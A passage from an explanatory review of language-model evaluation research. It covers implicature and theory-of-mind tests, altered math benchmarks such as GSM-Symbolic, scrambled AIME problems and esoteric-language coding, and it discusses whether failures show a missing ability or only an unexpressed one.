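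The dataset also separates conventional implicatures from those that depend on the situation. The reply "Some" to "You know all these people?" means "not all" in almost any context. The reply "I've gotta get up early" to the offer of a drink is a refusal only because late drinking and early rising don't go together. Both people and most models were less accurate on the second type. GPT-4 outperformed Command mainly on the conventional items, and the two models were about equally accurate on the others. A model could learn the conventional cases as a fact about the word "some", so correct answers to them are weaker evidence that it infers what a speaker means.

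GPT-4 reached 86.5% when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. In one item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is a bus. A model that took "can't" as a sign of "no" would get this wrong. GPT-4 got it wrong with all six wordings of the prompt when it did not write out its reasoning, and right with five of the six when it did. This is only one item, however, and Ruis and colleagues found no sign that word cues could explain scores on the whole dataset.

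### What the wrong answers reveal

A yes-or-no test has only one possible wrong answer. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used multiple-choice questions in which most of the wrong options correspond to a particular kind of mistake. In one story, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable. The question is why Jane gives this reply.

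- She doesn't want to discuss the topic (correct).
- She thinks it is the best latte in town (literal).
- The man makes unbelievable lattes (an association between words in the story).
- A coffee break isn't a good time to discuss men (non-literal, but wrong).

The test covers seven phenomena: polite deceit, indirect requests, irony, evasive or otherwise uncooperative replies, metaphor, humour and coherence between two sentences. The largest models beat chance on almost all of them. They did worst on humour, irony and uncooperative replies, all of which break a listener's expectations.

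When the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was wrong, it tended to choose the literal option, as people do, but more often than they did. Other explanations predict different errors. If a model guessed among three wrong options whenever it missed the intended meaning, the chance that ten errors would all be literal would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. A model that matched words between the story and the options would favour the options written to attract word matching.

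Two of the smaller models, GPT-2 and the smallest Flan-T5, chose the correct option no more often than chance, but their errors differed. GPT-2 spread its answers over all the options, while Flan-T5 preferred the literal one. Flan-T5 had apparently processed the sentences but missed what the speaker meant by them, whereas GPT-2's answers give no sign that it had processed them.

Literal errors don't prove that a model followed the story. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the words and sentences of each story but left the question and options intact, the best models still scored reasonably well on most tasks. Metaphor was the clearest exception. The words alone must often be enough to pick out the right option. But removing the story completely hurt models and people in a similar pattern, with the largest loss for irony. A reader can't recognise "It is so pleasant here" as ironic without knowing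 that the children are fighting.

These comparisons are coarse because there are only 20 to 40 items per phenomenon. Hu and colleagues also could not tell whether the models represented anything like a speaker's beliefs or relied on regularities in text.

### Altered false-belief stories

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with stories about someone who is mistaken. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. A child who says that Sam expects chocolate can separate Sam's belief from the truth. The ability to reason about other people's mental states is called *theory of mind*.

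In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved such stories about as well as nine-year-old children, and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the stories so that the usual answer was wrong. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" when it completed the sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag.

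| Story | Probability of "chocolate" (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, where "chocolate" is correct | 99 |
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam can't read | 98 |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it contains popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |

The model seems to have followed the label regardless of what Sam knew. But the result for the transparent bag depended on the question. When the text continued "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported a failure on this prompt too, but later found that it contained an accidental double space. With the extra space, the model preferred "chocolate".

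Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication problems and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. The argument is sound but limited. A general rule would cover the altered stories, but understanding a story about a transparent bag takes several steps, and the failure doesn't show which one went wrong.

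Some of the altered stories could also be clearer. In one, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out, and the question is where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%. According to the story, neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away. This is true of Mark only for the time after he left, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he doesn't know about the move.

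Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which GPT-4 fails. They took 14 stories about transparent containers, added one piece of information at a time, and sampled 20 answers to each version. GPT-4 gave the right answer 20% of the time on the unmodified stories. Explaining that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she looked and recognised what was inside raised it to 90%.

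Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was not just matching the stories to familiar ones, because the successful version was no closer to the original test than the failed one. GPT-4 could use the fact that the character knew the contents, but it didn't infer this from her looking at a transparent container. They add that this inference is part of theory of mind, so GPT-4's ability was not robust.

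The extra sentence may also have helped by drawing attention to the contents. To check this, they replaced "recognizes" with "visualizes", and GPT-4 scored 56%. About half of the 69-point gain therefore remained without any mention of recognition. GPT-4 scored only 27% when the sentence was changed so that she recognised what the label said, which rules out the added length as the main cause.

Their results support the broader objection that altering a test can add difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. They cite several sources for this objection, including *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which Ullman co-wrote. They also note a report that people did relatively badly on the transparent-container stories, which makes GPT-4's low score harder to interpret.

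### How newer models do

Developers have long since replaced all of the models that produced these scores. The newer models come close to people on ordinary interpretation. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number on a scale between two opposites. For example, the clue "early winter" stood for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and people's average guess was 76. On 100 such problems, the largest models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed almost as accurately as people. The guesses of the best model in each family had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses.

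The spread of the models' guesses was less human-like, because people's answers varied more. This may not be a defect, since the human answers came from 40 different people, and one person asked 40 times might also give similar answers each time.

The study also tested models as speakers, with and without a formal account of implicature called the *Rational Speech Act* framework. It starts from a literal listener L₀, who assigns probabilities to states of the world s after hearing an utterance u. A speaker then prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the true state, and a pragmatic listener L₁ reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

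$$P_S(u\mid s) = \frac{P_{L_0}(s\mid u)}{\sum_{u'}P_{L_0}(s\mid u')}, \qquad P_{L_1}(s\mid u) \propto P_S(u\mid s)\,P(s).$$

Suppose the only utterances are "some" and "all", and the cat is equally likely to have eaten part of the fish or all of it. The literal meaning of "some" fits both states, so L₀ gives each a probability of 1/2. A speaker who knows that the cat ate everything will say "some" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1), or 1/3. If the cat ate only part of the fish, the speaker always says "some". A listener who hears "some" and considers how the speaker chooses between the two words therefore gives the implicature "not all" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

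Adding this calculation did not significantly improve the models' guesses as listeners, but it did improve the clues they gave as speakers, even compared with step-by-step reasoning. So the models could interpret clues well without fully using that ability when they chose their own.

In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used language models to propose and rate alternative wordings or interpretations, and a fixed program to combine the ratings. The language models were good at proposing alternatives but worse at rating them on theoretical measures than at giving intuitive judgements. The combined systems often reached high accuracy even when one component did poorly, so their accuracy is weak evidence that every step worked as intended.

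Models still fail some tasks about beliefs when the stories are altered. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports 14 scores on modified tasks for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Eight are perfect, three are 0.5 and three are zero. Such round numbers suggest that each score is based on very few questions. In their written reasoning, models sometimes identify a story as a classic false-belief test, so their success on the standard version may be partly due to familiarity.

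*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give other agents particular beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, but its success depended more on context than theirs. Wrong answers to questions about beliefs predicted failure on the matching planning tasks for some models, but not for GPT-5.

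## Altered versions of familiar test problems

Ullman's transparent bag is one of many tests that alter a familiar problem to see whether a model can still solve it. Much of this research uses school mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer and a program can generate new versions in large numbers. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The edit leaves the reasoning that the problem requires unchanged.
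2. The model does worse on the edited problem.
3. Its success on the original therefore rested on memorised items or surface patterns.

The first step can fail because an edit may make a problem harder, and the second because a lower score may be due to chance. Even if both hold, the third doesn't strictly follow, because a model may have learned the right procedure but carry it out less reliably when the numbers are large or the text is long.

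Some kinds of edit preserve a problem's reasoning better than others. The table applies four kinds to one problem: "Mia buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" The answer is 8 dollars.

| Edit | Example | New answer | What may make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar buys 7 pens at 13 dollars each and pays with a 100-dollar note | 9 | Larger numbers |
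| Irrelevant addition | Two of Mia's pens are smaller than the others | 8 | The solver has to decide which numbers matter |
| Extra step | Mia gets 25% off the pens | 11 | More calculations |
| Changed rules | All the numbers are in base 9, so "20" means eighteen | 6 | An unfamiliar way of calculating |

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. Its test problems may be in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o and o1-preview, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

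Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new sets. The difference was clear for models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3, and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing only the names left most models near their original scores, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had trained on the original problems. They also hypothesise, much more broadly, that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

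They also take the variation between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. But both models averaged around 80%, and a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 points, across sets of 100. The best and worst of 50 such sets would usually differ by about 18 points. The variation does show that a model can solve a problem with one choice of names and numbers and fail with another. It is no larger than we would expect from the models' overall accuracy.

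### Are the drops larger than chance?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison with 20 of the 25 models, all open and with at most 27 billion parameters. They argue that Mirzadeh and colleagues should have tested whether each model's drop was statistically significant, and that such a test must account for the templates.

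Like HANS items from the same template, the 50 versions of a problem are not independent pieces of evidence. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that gives each problem its own baseline difficulty:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here V is 0 for an original item and 1 for a new version. The *random intercept* u_j makes all versions of problem j easier or harder by the same amount on the logit scale, so β₁ measures the effect of the edit between versions of the same problem. The exponential of β₁ is an odds ratio. If this ratio is 0.5, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time in its original form (odds of 4 to 1) has odds of 2 to 1 in a new version, a success rate of 67%.

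To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the regression on 2,000 resamples of the problems, keeping all versions of a problem together. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and none did significantly better.

| Model | Originals (%) | New versions (%) | p | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | < 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
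| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

If nothing had changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

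A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Each problem has only one original version, so each model's original score is based on just 100 answers and is imprecise. The base version of Llama 3 8B had a significant drop of 7.6 points, but the chat version's drop of 7.1 points was not significant. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 25,000 tries. But the scores are not independent, because all the models answered the same problems. If the new versions were slightly harder than the originals, nearly every score would fall, even for models that had never seen the originals.

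The new versions do seem to be harder in one respect, the size of their numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of problems using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers above a certain value was 12 percentage points higher in the new versions than in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

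To test how much number size matters, Długosz and colleagues added the sum of the base-10 logarithms of each problem's numbers to the regression. This sum grows by about 1 for every extra digit. Larger numbers predicted more errors in four of the eight models. After they controlled for number size, the drop was no longer significant for Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B Instruct, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B Instruct.

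A model's drop can lose statistical significance after adjusting for number size even when number size explains little of it. Gemma 2B's p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, but its odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. Number size explains much more of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini.

Changing the prompt gives a better test of the role of arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python function for each problem, then ran the code to get the answer. With this prompt, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new versions, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Evidently it could set up the new calculations but had trouble carrying them out. Python barely improved its score on the original problems, so phi-2 was already getting most of those calculations right. The original numbers may be easier, or phi-2 may have memorised the answers.

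Other interpretations in the paper are less convincing. Długosz and colleagues conclude that Gemma 2B has trouble keeping track of which value belongs to which object, because it no longer scored lower on the new versions than on the originals when the prompt made it list the given quantities first. But the gap closed mostly because the model got worse at the originals, where its score fell from 19% to 12%. Its score on the new versions rose only from 12.0% to 14.5%.

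The two studies' scores for some models also differ by more than 20 points. Długosz and colleagues suspect that differences in model versions and prompt details are the cause. In their comparison table, the base and chat models in each of five pairs have identical GSM-Symbolic scores, which may be a copying error.

The re-evaluation leaves out the four proprietary models, all from OpenAI. It also leaves out the harder problems and the problems with irrelevant clauses, which produced the largest drops in the original paper.

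### Extra steps and irrelevant sentences

In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, and the question is what a 60-minute call costs. A harder version lowers the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, and the hardest also takes 25% off bills over 10 dollars. Accuracy fell with each added clause, by more each time. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this consistent with pattern matching, because the number of required steps grows only linearly.

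They acknowledge that a clause does not always add one step, and in this example each adds more. The original problem takes four operations: one subtraction, two multiplications and one addition. Adding a lower price after 25 minutes raises the total to seven, and adding the discount raises it to at least nine. A solver who knew the right procedure and got each operation right 97% of the time would score about 89%, 81% and 76% on the three versions. A lower score on longer problems is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned a general procedure.

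Adding an irrelevant clause to a math problem doesn't change the correct calculation, but it lowered every tested model's accuracy. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on such problems fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview's fell significantly.

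The answer of 185 suggests that the model failed because it turned every quantity into an operation. If it had lost track of a longer text, it could have given almost any number. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models tend to make this kind of error, for instance by treating "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. Counting how many wrong answers fit this pattern would strengthen the case.

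In another test from the same study, the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. These examples should have made the right calculation obvious, but some models hardly improved. Others improved a lot, including some that were much weaker on ordinary problems.

Even this edit may change the task slightly. Pupils learn that the numbers in a school problem are there to be used, so someone might take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave those kiwis out of the count. That reading is strained, but the solver now has to decide whether to count them, which the original problem didn't require.

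*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) edited the same 100 problems in several ways and at up to five levels of severity, producing 4,473 test items. It tested two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two weaker ones, GPT-4o-mini and phi4-mini. The table gives some of the scores in percent. Scores on edited problems give more weight to items whose text changed more.

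| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Long but unnecessary context | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |

The two stronger models coped with all of these edits. GPT-4o-mini did badly when irrelevant sentences were added, but phi4-mini, which was weaker on the original problems, did not. So being able to ignore irrelevant material doesn't simply follow from being able to solve the problems. The added sentences may not have been as tempting as the five small kiwis, so the results don't show that o4-mini would avoid that error.

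Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable, so the correct response was to object. When essential information was missing, the models objected 92% to 95% of the time. When the problem had an impossible premise, the three larger models objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. The weakest model, phi4-mini, objected 47% of the time.

These failures are poor evidence of memorisation. The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged the models from objecting to the problem. A model with an excellent procedure for solving problems can also still apply it to one that makes no sense. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of each response, which Golsefid says needs checking against human ratings.

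### Rewritten stories and scrambled text

Newer models still lose some accuracy on altered GSM8K problems. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite the problems with a different story but the same numbers and answer. A problem about the spread of a disease could become one about the spread of a rumour. The study tested 14 model configurations, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Compared with the original problems, average accuracy fell by 1.2 points on paraphrases, 2.4 on GSM-Symbolic, 4.0 on the new stories and 8.3 on rewritten GSM-Symbolic problems.

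The published figures imply that the models averaged about 97% on the original problems, so even a small drop of 2.4 points nearly doubles the error rate. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort lost 1.3 points on GSM-Symbolic and 7.6 points on the rewritten version of GSM-Symbolic.

However, part of the drop comes from how Singh and colleagues selected the rewrites. They first had three other models answer each one. If all three were right, the rewrite stayed in the main test set only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. This removed some easy rewrites, but the original problems were not filtered this way.

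Filtering out easy rewrites can lower a model's score without changing any of the problems. Suppose a model gets 99% of 900 easy rewrites right and 60% of 100 hard ones, for a total of 95.1%. If the filter removes half of the easy rewrites, the score falls to 91.9%. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the average relative drop reached about 28% with the strictest filter, which removes every rewrite that all three models solved.

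Some rewrites also take more steps than the originals. In one problem, a shopper starts with 1,100 dollars and has 11 dollars left. Another version gives the remainder as 1% of her money and the prices in cents. Human reviewers approved the items for quality and coherence, but a coherent item can still take more steps. A few rewrites were easier, such as one that gave the period as four weeks where the original gave only "April".

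Singh and colleagues also found more direct signs of memorisation. Some faulty rewrites changed the numbers so that the original answer was no longer correct, but models sometimes gave it anyway. A model that worked from the new numbers would be unlikely to get the original answer.

The *AIME* is an American mathematics competition whose problems are much harder than GSM8K's. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 reversible ways. Some reverse every word, some mix two problems letter by letter, and some write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explains how to recover the original for all but one, which only adds double negations.

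Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two open models. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, so the result is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

The paper argues that the scrambling keeps the difficulty constant. The mathematics is the same once the text is decoded, but decoding is extra work, and it is hard for a model that processes text in pieces larger than single letters. All the models did relatively well when the edit only replaced words or added double negations. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked along the columns. Since the mathematics was identical, the difference must come from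 the decoding or its side effects, such as using up the 32,000-token limit.

In another experiment, they left the text of every problem intact but asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one response, and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. Its wording was unchanged, so reliance on memorised wording can't explain the drop. Accuracy on altered problems could likewise fall because the model has more text to process.

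The table compares the main results. The percentages come from different models, baselines and scoring methods, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Edit | Source and models | Loss of accuracy | Is the difficulty the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Długosz and colleagues, 20 older open models | 5.3 points on average | Not quite, because the numbers are larger |
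| New names and numbers | Singh and colleagues, 14 newer configurations | 2.4 points on average | Not quite, for the same reason |
| New story | Singh and colleagues | 4.0 points on average | Not always, and the filter removes some easy items |
| Irrelevant clause | Mirzadeh and colleagues | Up to 65% | Same calculation, but the solver must choose what to use |
| Irrelevant sentences | Golsefid, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | At most 1.4 points | Nearly |
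| Scrambled text | Golikov and colleagues | 3% (GPT-5.4) to 53% (Nemotron-7B) | No, because of the decoding |

### Changed rules

A different approach is to change the rules of a task so that the familiar procedure gives a wrong answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for several tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including addition in bases other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine. To add 35 and 48, you add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, write 4 and carry 1, and then add 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. The answer is 84, but a model that follows the usual base-10 procedure will answer 83.

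Altered versions of familiar problems work like a challenge set. Wu and colleagues found that models did worse under the changed rules, and concluded that the models depend partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. The researchers also included simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule.

Most adults would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9 than in base ten, even though they understand how carrying works. So a low score in base 9 doesn't show whether a model lacks the general idea of a number base or has it but has had little practice with base 9. If a high proportion of its answers would be correct in base ten, that would at least show that the familiar procedure is interfering.

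*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains why familiarity might matter even when a model has partly learned the right rule. A language model learns by predicting text, so it should tend to give probable outputs even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of the paper's tests is decoding a simple cipher. According to Golikov and colleagues' summary of the results, the probability of the text strongly affects performance.

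Suppose a coded message decodes to "a bowl of soap". The model decodes letters fairly reliably, so the letters alone make "soap" 20 times as likely as "soup". But if "soup" is 100 times as likely as "soap" after "a bowl of", the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "soup", and the model gives the wrong answer. The same model would nearly always decode "a bowl of soup" correctly, so its accuracy would depend on the message even though its skill at decoding individual letters was the same.

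On this account, a model that does worse on unusual items hasn't necessarily memorised the usual ones. It may combine a rule that works fairly well with a bias toward likely answers. GPT-5.4's small losses on scrambled AIME problems show that a newer model can decode quite complicated text, but they don't test this effect, because the decoded text is ordinary mathematical English and the problems are public. A bias toward likely text would therefore help the model recover the right words.

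Rare programming languages change the rules more drastically. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models to solve them in five *esoteric* languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. Programs in Whitespace, for example, consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and programs in Shakespeare look like the script of a play. In principle, these languages can solve any problem that Python can, and the prompt included full documentation.

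The developers keep their training data secret, so Sharma and Chopra used the number of projects tagged with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough guide to how much of that language the models were trained on. The table shows these counts and the best score for each language across all models and prompting methods.

| Language | GitHub projects | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
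| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

The models solved only problems from the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by 0.8 points. GPT-5.4 got the best score when it could run its programs, see the errors and revise its code up to five times. It solved 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%), all among the 20 easy ones.

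The scores in Python and JavaScript show that the models could find suitable algorithms, so the failures must come from expressing them in the new language. When GPT-5.4 worked from the documentation alone, 70% to 100% of its programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare broke the rules of the language and never ran. For example, its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, but 35% to 60% of attempts ran without crashing and gave the wrong output.

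Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design as well as rare. Brainfuck has eight commands, which do little more than move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat. A Brainfuck program that adds two numbers of several digits has to convert characters into numbers and back. Befunge-98 has single commands for reading, adding and printing a number. It has far fewer GitHub projects than Brainfuck but a higher best score, so the amount of training data can't be the only thing that affects scores.

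A language that was equally rare but easy to use would give a clearer result. Sharma and Chopra cite such an experiment with Pyth, a little-used language derived from Python. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Perhaps the examples showed how the two languages correspond, which let the models apply what they had learned about Python. If so, their programming skill carried over to a new language when much of Python still applied.

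## Missing ability or unexpressed ability

Sharma and Chopra could not blame the failures in Whitespace on a lack of programming skill, because the models had perfect scores in Python. Most tests have no such comparison, so researchers need other ways to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't show it.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for human language in the 1960s. *Competence* is what speakers know about their language, and *performance* is what they do with it when they are tired, distracted or short of memory. English speakers struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but not with "The cat the dog chased bit the rat". The longer sentence uses the same rule twice. Limited memory explains why speakers struggle with it, so their struggle is poor evidence that they don't know the rule.

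The usual argument from a model's failure runs as follows:

1. The model failed the test.
2. A model with the ability would have passed.
3. Therefore the model lacks the ability.

The second premise holds only if the test demands nothing beyond the ability, or nothing that the model can't easily supply. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it doesn't. A model with the ability passes 90% of the time and one without it passes 5% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

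$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 0.10.$$

If the test also has a confusing answer format, so that a model with the ability passes only 30% of the time, the same failure leaves the probability at about 42%.

The distinction between missing and unexpressed ability is easy to abuse, because someone defending a model can always claim that it has the ability but failed to use it. To make that claim testable, they have to name what prevented the model from using the ability. Removing that obstacle should then restore the model's score, but should do little for a model that lacks the ability.

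### What else a test demands

Developmental psychologists face the same problem with children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question. They call such extra difficulties *task demands*. Hu and Frank apply the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). To test whether a model can distinguish the correct "The keys are here" from the incorrect "The keys is here", a researcher can ask it which sentence is grammatical or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities doesn't require the model to interpret the word "grammatical" or follow an answer format.

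Hu and Frank found that models scored lower on more demanding tests, and that the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training data. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how much an ability depends on size. But a model may pass an easier test without having the ability. For example, it could prefer "The keys are here" because "keys are" is a common pair of words, without having learned a general rule of agreement.

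Comparisons between language models and people are unfair if the people get more help. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Lampinen (2022) re-examined a claim that people handle nested sentences better than language models. The people had been given instructions and practice, while the models had been given only the test sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had. The human data also suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences before they had practised.

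In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) asks how we can tell a deep difference between people and machines from a superficial one. For example, an image classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, so a pattern too faint for a human eye can change its answer. People's resistance to such patterns may reflect the limits of their eyes more than how they recognise objects.

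Comparisons with humans also require checking how well humans perform. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often measure machines against an inflated view of human competence, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation". On HANS, the challenge set for overlap heuristics in NLI, a model with 77% accuracy on non-entailment items would look poor beside a perfect reader but would match the crowd workers who took the test.

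Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, adds that researchers often cite the failures of old models as evidence of the limits of the best current ones. He argues that this damages the field's credibility and makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. BERT's HANS scores are good evidence about BERT, but by 2024 GPT-4 was avoiding most of the same errors.

For someone deciding whether to use a model, an ability that appears only under special conditions isn't robust, because most users won't supply those conditions. This is less relevant to what the model learned. A model that succeeds after one clarifying sentence has probably learned something different from a model that fails however the researcher words the question.

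The reply is stronger when the help supplies part of the ability than when it helps with the answer format. Pi and colleagues supplied part of the ability when they told GPT-4 that a character recognised what was in a transparent container. In Ruis and colleagues' test of indirect replies, the examples with random answers helped with the format.

### The analogy dispute

Letter-string analogies show how hard it can be to agree on what a test demands. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, including this one.

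Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated such problems with shuffled alphabets given in the prompt. For example, if the new alphabet begins "h q t b n x" and "h q t b" changes to "h q t n", then "q t b n" should change to "q t b x". People remained accurate on simple problems, but the accuracy of GPT models fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' analogical reasoning was less general than people's.

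Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting, because a model has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. This meets the condition for a good performance explanation, since they named an obstacle and removed it. Code that counts positions doesn't by itself determine which change to apply, so the model still had to work that out.

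However, Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. The example above requires only that, so trouble with counting seems more likely to explain failures on problems that skip letters. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they extended their tests to puzzles with grids of digits and analogies between stories. On the digit puzzles, the models did clearly worse than people on one of two altered versions. On the stories, the order of the answer options affected the models' choices but not people's, which trouble with counting can't explain.

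Wrong answers to the letter problems could help settle the dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4. A model that followed the ordinary alphabet would change "q t b n" to "q t b o", while one that miscounted would tend to give a letter near "x" in the shuffled list. Later models may not make either mistake.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

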